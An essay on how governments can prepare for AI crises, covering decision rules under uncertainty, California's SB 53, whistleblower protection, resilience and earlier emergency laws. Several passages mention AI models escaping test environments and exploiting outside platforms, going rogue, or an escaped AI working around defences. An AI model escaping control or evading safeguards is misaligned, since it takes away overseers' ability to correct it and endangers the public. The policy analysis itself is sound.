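Two forms of coordination, mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries, led the rankings under most of the rules. Under the decisive-only rule, however, mobilising institutions passed in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a model's deployment passed in 32%, the highest share. Coordination helps a little in most crises, while containment matters in fewer of them but can decide the outcome. Four kinds of containment, aimed at computing power, models, deployment and infrastructure, were also the only capabilities needed in existential scenarios but not in global catastrophes. Preparing for existential scenarios as well might therefore take only a few extra measures.

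The team judged that governments would generally have to prepare, rather than improvise, all but one of the capabilities it rated. The shortfall was larger for loss of control (62%) and concentration of power (57%) than for biological and cyber threats (38% and 36%), where existing institutions could do more. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 capabilities at once, none of them replaceable, so a government that lacked even one might still fail.

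These results rest on 13 of the 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice by members of the team. Mengesha and colleagues call their ratings underpowered and say they treat the ranking as tentative. The agreement between the rules also calls for caution, because the rules overlap and so will tend to produce similar rankings. Do-no-harm is a stricter version of no-regret, worst-case is a stricter version of load-bearing, and four of the five rules require a capability to be at least partly effective. The fifth, which sets a higher bar for effectiveness, was the only one that changed the order.

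The finding about coordination still supports some cheap steps, such as naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis in advance. The method doesn't specify when a government should invest in the expensive capabilities, and its designers deliberately left out triggers.

### When the decision rules disagree

Suppose a government can afford one of three measures. A coordination office would assign a lead agency to each kind of AI crisis. A testing law would require outside examination of models before release. A shutdown capability would give the government the legal powers and equipment to cut off any data centre within an hour. The invented scores below show each measure's net benefit compared with doing nothing.

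| | No serious incident | Wave of AI hacking | Biological attack | AI escapes control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination office | 2 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 95 |
| Testing law | −5 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Shutdown capability | −20 | −15 | −10 | 100 | 60 |

The coordination office is the only measure that yields some gain in every future, so a planner who insists on no-regret measures picks it. A planner who wants insurance against the worst case instead picks the shutdown capability, which is worth most if an AI escapes control.

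A measure's regret in a given future is the gap between its score and the best score in that column. A planner using minimax regret picks the measure whose largest regret is smallest. The coordination office's largest regret is 95, in the future where an AI escapes control, because it scores 5 there and the shutdown capability scores 100. The shutdown capability's largest regret is 60, in the biological attack, and the testing law's is 40, in the escape, so this planner picks the testing law.

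All three planners accept the same scores but disagree about which kind of loss a government should try hardest to avoid, and more research on AI will not settle that disagreement.

### How far to trust the answer

The choice of futures can decide the result. If the planners leave out the future with no serious incident, the testing law gains in every remaining column and becomes a no-regret measure. The pilot has this weakness because its scenarios are all crises. Its no-regret score measures how many crises a capability would help with, but not whether the capability would be worth paying for if no crisis came. A very expensive capability can also pass, because money alone counts as the lowest level of side effect.

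Adding a future can matter just as much. The government might add one in which thieves steal several models from the examiners. If the testing law scores −60 in that future, the coordination office 5 and the shutdown capability −20, the testing law's largest regret rises to 65, and the shutdown capability becomes the minimax-regret choice.

Rules that count scenarios have a different problem, which is that their results depend on how many scenarios of each kind are included. Adding ten more hacking scenarios with the same scores would raise the rank of every measure against hacking in a method like the pilot's, but would leave minimax regret unchanged. Mengesha and colleagues accept that the mix of scenarios in their library acts as a hidden set of weights. They chose the conditions in advance, which lets critics see the slant and is an improvement on a list that officials assemble from their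 own worries. They also compared the library with five possible worlds that the UK government had described for 2030. Every scenario could happen in at least two of them, but only 14% fitted "Slow Burn".

The ratings are also a weak point. No government has ever had to contain an AI that escaped control, so any score for doing so is an informed guess. Planners can work out how wrong a guess would have to be to change the ranking. In the table, the testing law's score of 60 in the last column could fall to 40 before the law stopped being the best choice under minimax regret. If experts' scores for that box differ by 50 points, the ranking is of little use to a government.

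More raters would show how large such differences are, but with 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios, even one rater per pair means 1,820 judgments. Mengesha and colleagues suggest giving experts overlapping sets of cases and having them give their arguments in words, which someone else then turns into scores. AI models could do some of the rating if researchers first checked their ratings against those of human experts.

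Ignoring probabilities also discards information. Sarma and colleagues regard trends in computing power and capital investment, and the general shift towards earlier forecasts, as fairly robust signals, though they put little trust in specific dates. A planner who knows this has good reason to doubt that AI progress will stop next month, yet an unweighted table counts that future as much as any other. Mengesha and colleagues reply that weights are easy to add but bring back the prediction problem the method was meant to avoid.

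Planners can get some of the benefit by adding probabilities last, as a break-even figure. Suppose the three dangerous futures in the original table are equally likely. The testing law then has the best average score unless the chance of no serious incident is above about 85%. Officials whose estimates of that chance run from 20% to 80% could all support the law. They would still have to discuss whether the three dangers are equally likely, since the shutdown capability would have the best average score if an escape were much more likely than the other two.

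## Measures worth taking now whatever the date

A mandatory testing law loses money if no serious incident ever happens, so officials need at least a rough estimate of how likely one is before they adopt it. Advocates of some cheaper measures say governments can adopt them without that estimate. Winter and Bullock list the best-known of these measures in their April 2026 essay on radical optionality.

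The essay starts from four assumptions. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, has a real chance of arriving within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. A technology of such military importance will eventually need some government oversight. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

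The urgency comes from the long lead time. Sceptics are more likely to reject the ten-year figure, which the essay does not defend. Bullock (2026) restated the case in July, relying only on "some possibility" within about 15 years.

Winter and Bullock want governments to require AI companies to report on their models and publish their safety policies. They also want governments to protect whistleblowers, pay for model evaluations, hire experts and help companies guard their models against theft. They want Congress to leave state AI laws alone until it has a federal rule to replace them. They leave out broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them.

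### Does a 5% chance justify any price?

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on these measures. They say that even if there is a 95% chance that the money is wasted, a 5% chance of some benefit during the most important invention in history repays the cost a thousand times over.

Spending K on a measure pays off on average if p × B is greater than K, where p is the chance that the measure helps and B is the benefit if it does. The argument gives a value for p but not for B. Suppose that $100 trillion is at stake, roughly a year of world economic output, and that a measure has a 5% chance of protecting 0.2% of it. The expected benefit is $10 billion. That is a thousand times the cost of a $10 million reporting office, but a $10 billion programme with the same effect would only break even. If the measure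 had the same chance of protecting just a millionth of the stakes, its expected benefit would be $5 million, half the cost of the office.

The argument for acting now works for measures that cost little compared with a national budget and could plausibly make a noticeable difference. It is a good answer to a finance ministry that wants proof of the danger before paying for twenty testers.

The no-regret test doesn't help choose between measures that compete for the same specialists or the same place on the legislative calendar, because almost all of them pass it. It also leaves out the chance that a measure does harm, which deserves the same weight as the chance that it helps.

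Winter and Bullock guard against harm by excluding anything that would noticeably slow innovation. But a critic can reply that if the stakes are so high that money hardly matters, some lost innovation hardly matters either, and use the same 5% to justify the strict licensing that Winter and Bullock reject. They answer that the benefits of AI may be as large as its risks, since powerful AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. That is reasonable, but it requires someone to estimate each measure's benefits and harms.

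The table gives rough judgements of who pays for the main measures and what they yield. Nobody has measured these effects.

| Measure | Who pays | Danger comes early | Danger comes late | Danger never comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to government | A few companies and a small public office | Officials may hear of it before the public does | Officials have years of practice | Small loss |
| Published safety frameworks | The largest developers | Outsiders can see a company's plan but not whether it works | Legislators have evidence for better rules | Small loss |
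| Whistleblower protection | Employers, through lawsuits and leaks | An employee may reveal a hidden danger | Same | Employees can still reveal lesser hazards |
| Public evaluators | Taxpayers | Trained testers, if the government hired them in time | Trained testers, if they stay | Testers find ordinary software flaws |
| Safer software and better public health | Taxpayers, hospitals, utilities and software firms | Partial protection | Much fuller protection | Fewer ordinary hacks and epidemics |

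### Reports and published frameworks

Under a reporting rule, companies send information to a government office that can keep it confidential. The Biden administration proposed such a rule through the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department. Companies building the most advanced models would have reported their safety test results and how they protected the models from theft. Winter and Bullock estimated the total burden as about five companies sending one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to what they would report and how often. Some conservatives objected to basing the rule on the Defense Production Act, and the government dropped it after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

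Sending an email takes little effort if the company has already done the work it describes. The government also has to read the reports and guard them, since a file on how five companies protect their models would be valuable to foreign spies. Winter and Bullock think that US states generally lack the capacity to handle such material securely, so they prefer federal reporting. The rule is low-regret if a competent office receives the reports, but otherwise it could do more harm than good.

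Published frameworks let academics and journalists, as well as officials, check a company's plans. The main law requiring them is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act also makes developers publish a safety protocol, and Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The paper describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

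SB 53 places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks, review it at least once a year, and explain any material change within 30 days, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). It must also send the state a risk assessment every three months or on another reasonable written schedule, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives the maximum fine as $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the revenue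 threshold.

The extra cost and benefit should both be small, because the leading companies were already publishing similar documents voluntarily. The main gain is that a company can no longer quietly stop publishing, or ignore its own promises without legal risk.

The evidence on the cost of compliance is indirect. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and has published its framework. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state in August 2026 to amend the law to "expand safeguards". A company would be unlikely to ask for this if it found the law crippling. But these are two of the richest developers, and they may hope to shape future rules, so their support does not show what compliance costs a company just above the revenue threshold.

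There is even less evidence on how officials use the reports. The state must publish its first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports in 2027, according to the security company ObjectSecurity, and until then the public has no official count. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain the incident reports through records requests and that even the legislators who receive them may get redacted versions. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials have learned anything from the reports that they had not already learned from the news.

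Critics doubt that the disclosures are reliable. Moses writes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) that companies' risk reports consistently underestimate threats and have left out cases of AI models going rogue. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intent", although catastrophic risks call for verified compliance. The state has no systematic way to check whether a company follows its framework, so enforcement depends heavily on journalists and on employees who speak up.

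### Whistleblowers and evaluators

California already protects employees who report that their company has broken the law. But an AI company can create a serious danger without breaking any law. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Releasing a model like that without warning would probably have been legal.

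SB 53 partly fills this gap by protecting some employees who disclose catastrophic risks even if nobody has broken a law. It covers only staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" those risks, and late amendments narrowed eligibility (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). An engineer who found a dangerous capability while working on billing software might not qualify.

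A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect anyone who tells a suitable government agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. US railway workers already have similar protection for reporting hazards. Employers would face some extra lawsuits from disgruntled former staff, and a badly drafted law could make it easier to take trade secrets. But of the measures for gathering information, this one comes closest to being no-regret, because a company that does not retaliate would have almost nothing to do under such a law, and the protection would be as useful in 2040 as in 2027.

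Hiring evaluators costs more and takes longer. Winter and Bullock consider hiring the most important part of building government capacity, and think both the US and the EU are failing at it. AI companies can pay many times a government salary, and Bullock mentions ten-figure pay packages at Meta. Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times the funding of its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though Britain has a much smaller economy and AI industry.

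One proposal is a reserve corps of private experts the government could call on in an emergency. This would cost less than permanent staff, but many of the best candidates work for the companies they would have to judge. Testers also need access to models, which governments can arrange in advance through testing agreements.

California's new audit laws show how long even light measures can take. One creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, and the state has until May 2027 to set the criteria for approving them. The other requires AI auditors to register and meet independence standards, but only from 2029. Moses points out that neither law requires any developer to undergo an audit. If dangerous capabilities come early, a government that started hiring testers in 2026 may have them trained in time, while one that waits for the audit market to mature probably won't.

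### The case for resilience

The measures described so far help governments learn about a danger. Resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, reduces the damage directly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks and must become central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that governments can rely on keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands.

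Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that limits on nuclear weapons work as well as they do because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, since its core techniques are well known and the best models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones. A government that relies on restricting access depends on a single barrier, which one technical advance that made training cheaper could break.

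Kapoor and Narayanan take their main evidence from computer security. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software unexpected inputs until something fails, have long found flaws on a scale no human can match. Anyone can download them, including criminals, but defenders used them too, with better access to the systems under test, and fuzzers became a standard part of defence. Society coped with earlier waves of internet attacks through safer browsers, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. For AI, Kapoor and Narayanan want the same kind of help to reach schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies.

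A biological attacker needs materials and equipment as well as information. Governments can therefore require better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, track access to dangerous materials, and pay trusted experts to look for gaps. These steps work whether or not the attacker uses AI.

Resilience is expensive, but it has large benefits even if the AI danger never comes. Suppose a programme to secure hospital computers costs $1 billion and would prevent $800 million of damage from ordinary criminals. Its protection against the AI danger then has to be worth only the remaining $200 million, and a 5% chance of preventing a $4 billion attack would be worth that much.

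### Where resilience falls short

Critics answer that resilience is too slow. If a hospital takes two years to replace its old computers and criminals get a dangerous model a few months after its developer does, the hospital has to start long before the model exists. This is a strong reason to begin now, but also a reason not to rely on resilience alone, because a country that has only just begun will be poorly protected if the danger comes early. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warned in *Load-Bearing* (December 2026) that the operators of critical infrastructure in the US were adopting AI faster than they could guard against its risks, so some systems may be getting more exposed.

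Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this. They do not expect a smooth transition, and note that 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites in the early years of internet attacks. They also admit in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that resilience requires many agencies to work together, which the US government does badly, and that resilience efforts have had underwhelming results so far. They say restrictions may help in the short run by giving defenders time. A few extra months help a software company that can repair a flaw in a week much more than a power company that must replace equipment.

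Some threats may be too severe for resilience. A hospital can restore its records from a backup after a hack, but an engineered disease could kill many people before anyone has a vaccine, and DNA screening fails if the attacker finds one supplier that doesn't screen. An AI that escaped human control might also look for ways around each defence. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that Kapoor and Narayanan may be roughly right about jobs in 2035, but thinks AI could be more transformative than any earlier technology. If so, the history of browsers and fuzzers is a weak guide. There is a strong case for spending more on resilience, but not for dropping other defences. Kapoor and colleagues themselves recommend a broad portfolio of defences, including work on aligning AI with human intentions.

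### Light measures might displace stronger ones

Critics of California's SB 53 can point to the bill it replaced, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, undergo yearly outside audits and keep the ability to shut them down promptly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as "much narrower" and "very light-touch". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53 further, and that the bill lost safety and liability provisions along the way.

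The veto came before SB 53, so SB 53 cannot have caused it. It is also unclear whether a stronger bill could have become law while the governor who had vetoed one was still in office. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, both in SB 53 and in other states' bills. Debate continued after SB 53 passed. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on the resulting recommendations in January.

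California has still lost time. A state law usually takes effect the January after it passes, unless two-thirds of legislators vote for it to take effect immediately. A shutdown law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, more than three years after the veto.

Displacement is a greater danger at the federal level, where a weak law could cancel stronger state ones. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects to making SB 53 the national rule because the law lacks verification, and quotes Newsom's view that it "does a little, not enough". Congress would be unlikely to fix the gaps soon. In 2023 it passed only 27 bills that became law, which Winter and Bullock cite in arguing against a broad ban on state AI laws. They would accept a federal transparency law that replaced only state transparency laws. Congress could reduce the danger further by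 letting states require more than the federal minimum.

### Light measures might grow into heavy ones

Libertarians have the opposite worry, that a government given a new power will start to find reasons to use it. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect restrictions on AI to escalate, because each new model or open-weight release weakens existing restrictions and invites tighter ones. They mention the first draft of a 1995 US bill that would have criminalised putting any information about bomb-making on the internet.

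California provides some support for this worry. Less than 14 months after signing SB 53, Newsom released recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, a state power to order emergency shutdowns, and a power to cap the use of AI in designing its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Anyone who supported SB 53 because they believed regulation would stay light had reason to feel misled.

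However, the recommendations followed dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments and exploited flaws in outside platforms. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing laws like SB 53, explains that SB 53 was meant partly to produce evidence for later laws. Responding to new evidence is different from expanding a power just because it exists. The incidents might have led to heavy rules even if SB 53 had never passed, and Winter and Bullock argue that a government without information or expertise would probably write worse ones.

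A light rule can make a heavier one more likely, and whether that counts as a cost depends on whether the heavier rule is justified. Suppose a reporting rule costs $5 million and raises the chance of a $3 billion testing regime by one percentage point. If the regime is unnecessary, that adds an expected cost of $30 million, six times the direct cost. The higher chance is a benefit if the regime is worth having. People who disagree about heavy regulation can therefore disagree about whether a light measure is no-regret, even if they agree on what its paperwork will cost.

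Requiring a new legislative vote for every large step is a useful safeguard. California's officials cannot turn SB 53 into a licensing system on their own, and the shutdown power will exist only if legislators pass it. A law that let an agency add new duties without limit could expand much faster, with fewer people noticing.

### Keeping a measure easy to undo

A narrow measure is easier to repeal. Ending a rule that covers five companies requires five compliance teams to change their routines, but a rule that covers five thousand will have consultants, auditors and software sellers whose businesses depend on it and who will lobby to keep it. A narrow rule also does less damage while it lasts if it turns out to be a mistake. But it may miss a dangerous model from a small developer, and the definitions that set its limits can become outdated quickly.

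Review dates make officials reconsider measures they might otherwise forget. California's SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law every year, taking account of new technology and international standards (Governor of California, 2025). But if legislators ignore the recommendations, the law continues unchanged. A law with a sunset clause instead expires unless legislators renew it, which they often do.

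A review is more useful if the law sets its criteria in advance. Reviewers of a reporting rule could check how many reports officials received, whether any changed a decision, and how many hours each company spent on compliance. A rule that had taken thousands of hours and changed no decision in three years would be a good candidate for repeal, unless its main purpose was to keep a channel open for a rare emergency. California could start collecting this information now, before its first public summaries in 2027.

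Repealing a policy does not always undo its effects. A company cannot make a published trade secret confidential again, and a government that disbands its testing team may need years to rebuild it. Early choices also tend to last. Ziosi and colleagues expect the details that California settles first, such as which companies the law covers and how officials sort incident reports, to shape its approach for years. A government that wants to be able to change its policy later should therefore settle those details provisionally, and collect no more sensitive information than its staff can read and protect.

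## Laws drafted before a crisis: finance, pandemic and terrorism

If a measure is too burdensome to adopt early, governments can still draft it in advance and keep the draft until it is needed. In the 2008 banking crisis, the Covid-19 pandemic and the aftermath of 11 September 2001, officials turned earlier preparations into law within weeks. Those preparations ranged from rejected proposals to a sizeable part of a bill.

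| | US bank rescue | UK Coronavirus Act | USA PATRIOT Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready beforehand | A memo with four options | A draft bill of 22 clauses | Separate proposals that Congress had not passed |
| Main authors | Two Treasury officials | Health department and Cabinet Office planners | Justice Department and congressional committees |
| Crisis becomes plain | 15 September 2008, Lehman Brothers fails | 11 March 2020, the World Health Organization calls Covid-19 a pandemic | 11 September 2001 |
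| Government's text reaches legislators | 20 September | 19 March | 19 September |
| Law enacted | 3 October | 25 March | 26 October |
| Days from crisis to law | 18 | 14 | 45 |

No one had set a trigger in advance in any of these cases. Ministers and legislators decided during the crisis that it was time to act, so the starting dates are a matter of judgement.

### The bank plan of 2008

When the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed over a weekend in March 2008, the US Treasury had no worked-out plan for a larger failure. Two officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote one. They named it "Break the Glass", after a fire alarm behind a pane, and presented it to Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke in April, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*.

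The memo gave four ways to help banks that had lost too much on mortgages. The government could buy the bad mortgage assets, insure them, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky home loans so that fewer borrowers defaulted. *The Financial Crisis* (Swagel 2009), an inside account of these months, puts the proposed fund at $500 billion, twice one estimate of what US institutions would lose on mortgage securities.

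All four options needed a new law, yet the Treasury did not ask for one. The economy was still growing that spring, and Swagel thought it "unimaginable" that Congress would give the Treasury secretary such a fund. It was even harder to imagine Congress creating one and leaving it unused. Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), who all worked at the Treasury, recall in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* that officials there also feared a refusal might set off the collapse they were trying to prevent. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, therefore had to wait until he and Bernanke could honestly tell Congress that the financial system was about to fail. Swagel and his colleagues knew that it might be too late by then.

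Drafting can't remove a delay of this kind. The slowest step was political agreement, and officials could not take that step early.

Congress did grant one power ahead of need that summer. Investors were losing confidence in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that backed much of the US mortgage market. On 13 July Paulson asked for authority to put almost unlimited sums into them, hoping that the authority alone would calm investors and he would not have to use it. Congress agreed on 30 July. Investors stayed nervous, and on 7 September, less than six weeks later, the government took control of both companies under the new law.

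When Lehman Brothers failed, the Treasury had policy options it had prepared in the spring but no bill that a wary legislator could accept. Paulson and Bernanke went to congressional leaders on 18 September, and two days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets. One section caused an uproar because it would have stopped any court or agency from reviewing the secretary's decisions. Swagel later called the sparseness of the request a communications mistake.

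The House rejected a longer, negotiated version by 228 votes to 205 on 29 September. The S&P 500 share index fell 8.8% that day, its largest one-day fall since 1987. On 3 October the House passed an amended bill by 263 to 171. The law gave oversight to a congressional panel, a new inspector general and the Government Accountability Office.

### Why the Treasury changed course within days

Paulson had told Congress that he would buy mortgage assets and, by Swagel's account, he meant it. But the plan would have taken too long to carry out. The Treasury had more than 20,000 mortgage-backed securities to choose from, each built on a different pool of loans, and needed auctions to find fair prices. Advisers told it to expect small test auctions no earlier than December. Swagel thinks purchases would then have run at $5 billion to $10 billion a month, so spending the money could have taken two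 years or more.

Buying stakes in banks was much quicker. Treasury staff finished the terms between 9 and 13 October, and the heads of the nine largest banks accepted them on the 13th. The government had no legal power to make a healthy bank take its money, so the terms had to be attractive. It bought shares without ordinary voting rights and asked for a 5% dividend, rising to 9% after five years. By late January it had invested $194.2 billion in 317 institutions.

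The switch was legal because one broad clause let the secretary, after consulting Bernanke, buy any financial instrument if the purchase was necessary for market stability. Jester and colleagues had wanted broad wording because they doubted the asset plan from the start. The clause was broad enough that the Treasury later used it to invest in the car industry as well as in banks. A narrower law would have left the Treasury with $700 billion and no fast way to use it. An explicit request to buy into banks would also have failed. Swagel is sure that every House Republican would have voted against it.

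The memo deserves some credit for listing the purchase of bank shares as an option in the spring, but it was weak on execution. If the Treasury had worked out in April how long each option would take, it would have had good reason to prepare the share purchases first.

The rescue appears to have steadied the banks. The gap between two interest rates that measures banks' distrust of one another fell from nearly 3.5 percentage points to about 1, though a simultaneous government guarantee of bank debt also helped. Swagel, who concedes that an insider's account will look self-serving, suspects that seeking the law also did harm, because Paulson and Bernanke had to announce that disaster was close, which frightened households and firms into cutting their spending.

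### Britain's influenza bill

Britain had gone further and drafted legislation. *Covid-19*, a Cabinet Secretariat note of 9 March (Hammond and Sweeney, 2020), describes a draft Pandemic Flu Bill that came out of cross-government work led by the health department and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office's emergency planners. In evidence to the UK Parliament, the law professor Jeff King traced some of the Coronavirus Act 2020 to drafting done after Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal for an influenza pandemic.

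The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's copy of the draft *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* is dated 21 January 2020, ten days before Britain confirmed its first cases. Its 22 clauses would have let regulators register extra nurses and other health workers in an emergency, loosened the rules on mental health detention and care assessments, simplified the paperwork for deaths, and allowed ministers to close schools. None dealt with potentially infectious people or public gatherings.

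Influenza planning fitted Covid-19 badly in several respects, but officials judged that the two diseases did not require fundamentally different laws, according to a note published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Departments reviewed the draft, confirmed which provisions they could leave out and asked for additional ones. By 19 March the bill also covered infectious people, gatherings, food supply, sick pay, video court hearings and postponed elections (UK Government, *Coronavirus Bill Explanatory Notes*, 2020). The finished Act had 102 sections, more than four times as many as the January draft.

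The government introduced the Coronavirus Bill on a Thursday. The House of Commons took it through every stage the following Monday, and it became law on the Wednesday, six days before the officials' deadline. While the House of Lords was considering it, Tierney and King (2020) warned in *The Coronavirus Bill* that hasty law-making can produce confusing or ineffective law and undermine individual liberty. Parliament still won some changes, including on religious burials. The law firm HSF Kramer (2020) reported a cross-party attempt to cut the Act's two-year life to six months. Parliament settled on two years, with a vote on renewal every six months.

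Section 76 was one of the shortest clauses and one of the most important. It had no counterpart in the January draft, but it became the legal basis for the furlough scheme. King told the committee that the scheme ultimately funded 11 million jobs.

### Lockdowns under an older law

Ministers imposed England's lockdowns under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, not the new Act. Parliament had strengthened the 1984 Act in 2008 after the SARS outbreak. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *COVID-19 and the use and scrutiny of emergency powers* (2021) counted more than 100 sets of regulations under the 1984 Act. Ministers made 86 instruments through an urgent procedure that brought them into force immediately, before Parliament had approved them.

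The 1984 Act was a standing authority, meaning a power already in force, so ministers could use it sooner than they could have passed even a finished draft. Its use also received less scrutiny. One witness told a UK parliamentary committee that there had been a reasonable amount of accountability in advance for the Coronavirus Act but "concerningly little" for the lockdown rules, which were made under the 1984 Act.

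Police now had two new sets of rules to apply, and they often chose the wrong one. The Crown Prosecution Service handles most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales. Its *Coronavirus review findings, March-August 2021* shows that all 295 completed cases under the Coronavirus Act since March 2020 were wrongly charged. Under the lockdown and other health regulations, 445 of 2,098 were wrongly charged, or 21%. These are counts of offences. Under the regulations, prosecutors set out to review only cases in which someone had pleaded not guilty, so 21% is not the error rate for all charges.

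The problem lay in the Coronavirus Act's powers over potentially infectious people. The Justice Gap's *CPS review finds all prosecutions under the Coronavirus Act unlawful* reports that prosecutors reviewed the first 44 cases and found no evidence that any involved a potentially infectious person. Most of the mistakes seem to date from the Act's first weeks. According to the CPS's *September's coronavirus review findings*, 96% of that month's cases under the Act were charged in March and April 2020.

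Prosecutors easily saw that the charges were wrong, which suggests that rushed drafting was not to blame, even though these powers were missing from the January bill. The House of Lords Constitution Committee attributed much of the confusion to ministers and official guidance, which repeatedly misdescribed the law. The clauses had taken years to prepare, but apparently far less work had gone into planning how police officers would learn about them.

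### The PATRIOT Act

In September 2001 the US Justice Department had no complete anti-terrorism bill ready, but it could draw on earlier proposals that had failed. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the Clinton administration asked for wider use of roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone, but Congress left this out of its 1996 anti-terrorism law. In 2000 the administration proposed extending the rules for recording the numbers a phone dials to cover the internet. The same year the House Banking Committee approved new powers against foreign money laundering, but the full House never voted on them. Drug bills from 1999 and 2000 originally included a clause letting police search a home and tell the owner later, but legislators removed it.

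Versions of all four went into the PATRIOT Act. With so much material ready, the department sent Congress a draft eight days after the attacks, and Attorney General John Ashcroft wanted it passed within days.

Congress took five more weeks and used some of that time well. The department's draft had no expiry date, so the House Judiciary Committee added one before approving its own version by 36 votes to 0. House leaders then replaced that version overnight with a text closer to the Senate's, and members voted on the new text on 12 October with little chance to read it. The final bill passed the House by 357 to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1.

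Section 215 of the Patriot Act let investigators obtain business records for terrorism investigations. From 2006 a secret court let the government use it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk. When the programme became public in 2013, Representative Jim Sensenbrenner, who had introduced the Act in the House, said Congress had never intended this. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that section 215 had never authorised the programme.

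By contrast, federal court statistics for 2013 show about 11,000 requests for delayed-notice searches, of which only some 50 concerned terrorism. Most were for drug cases, which legislators had originally written the clause to address. When a crisis helps an old proposal become law, officials can still want it for its original purpose.

### What became of the expiry dates

The PATRIOT Act's sunset clause set 16 provisions to expire on 31 December 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It set a new expiry date for the other two, roving wiretaps and section 215, and later renewed them several times. Both lapsed briefly in June 2015, and Congress restored them under a law that ended the bulk collection of phone records. They expired in March 2020, when Congress and the president could not agree on terms.

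The clause therefore ended two provisions out of 16, after more than 18 years. It still had some value, because the 2015 deadline gave reformers bargaining power they would not otherwise have had. Powers outside the clause had no such deadline. One of these was the FBI's expanded power to demand records by "national security letter", without a judge's approval. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the bureau's requests rose from about 8,500 in 2000 to about 56,000 in 2004.

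The other two laws have a better record. The Treasury's authority to make new investments ended in October 2010, after one extension. Most of the Coronavirus Act's temporary powers ended on schedule in March 2022, although the six-monthly votes contributed little to this. MPs approved renewal each time, but they had to "take it or leave it", according to a Commons committee's findings reported in the Law Gazette. The committee's chair, William Wragg, complained in Local Government Lawyer's *Parliament was not given enough of a say on Coronavirus Act* that MPs never had the substantive debate ministers had promised.

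Bank panics and pandemic waves end visibly, and people then want the emergency powers gone. Terrorism has no clear end, and few legislators want to be blamed for letting a power lapse before the next attack. Dangerous AI capabilities look more like terrorism in this respect, because a capability does not disappear after its first misuse. A sunset clause in an AI law would probably work better if legislators had to vote on renewing each power separately.

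### How much time the drafts saved

Nobody can measure how many days the early drafting saved, because there is no matching crisis in which officials started from nothing. The best evidence comes from Britain, where officials had drafted 22 clauses seven weeks before the Cabinet Secretariat's note and built the new bill on them. In Washington, staff reviewed the options on the night of 17 September, and Paulson met congressional leaders the next evening.

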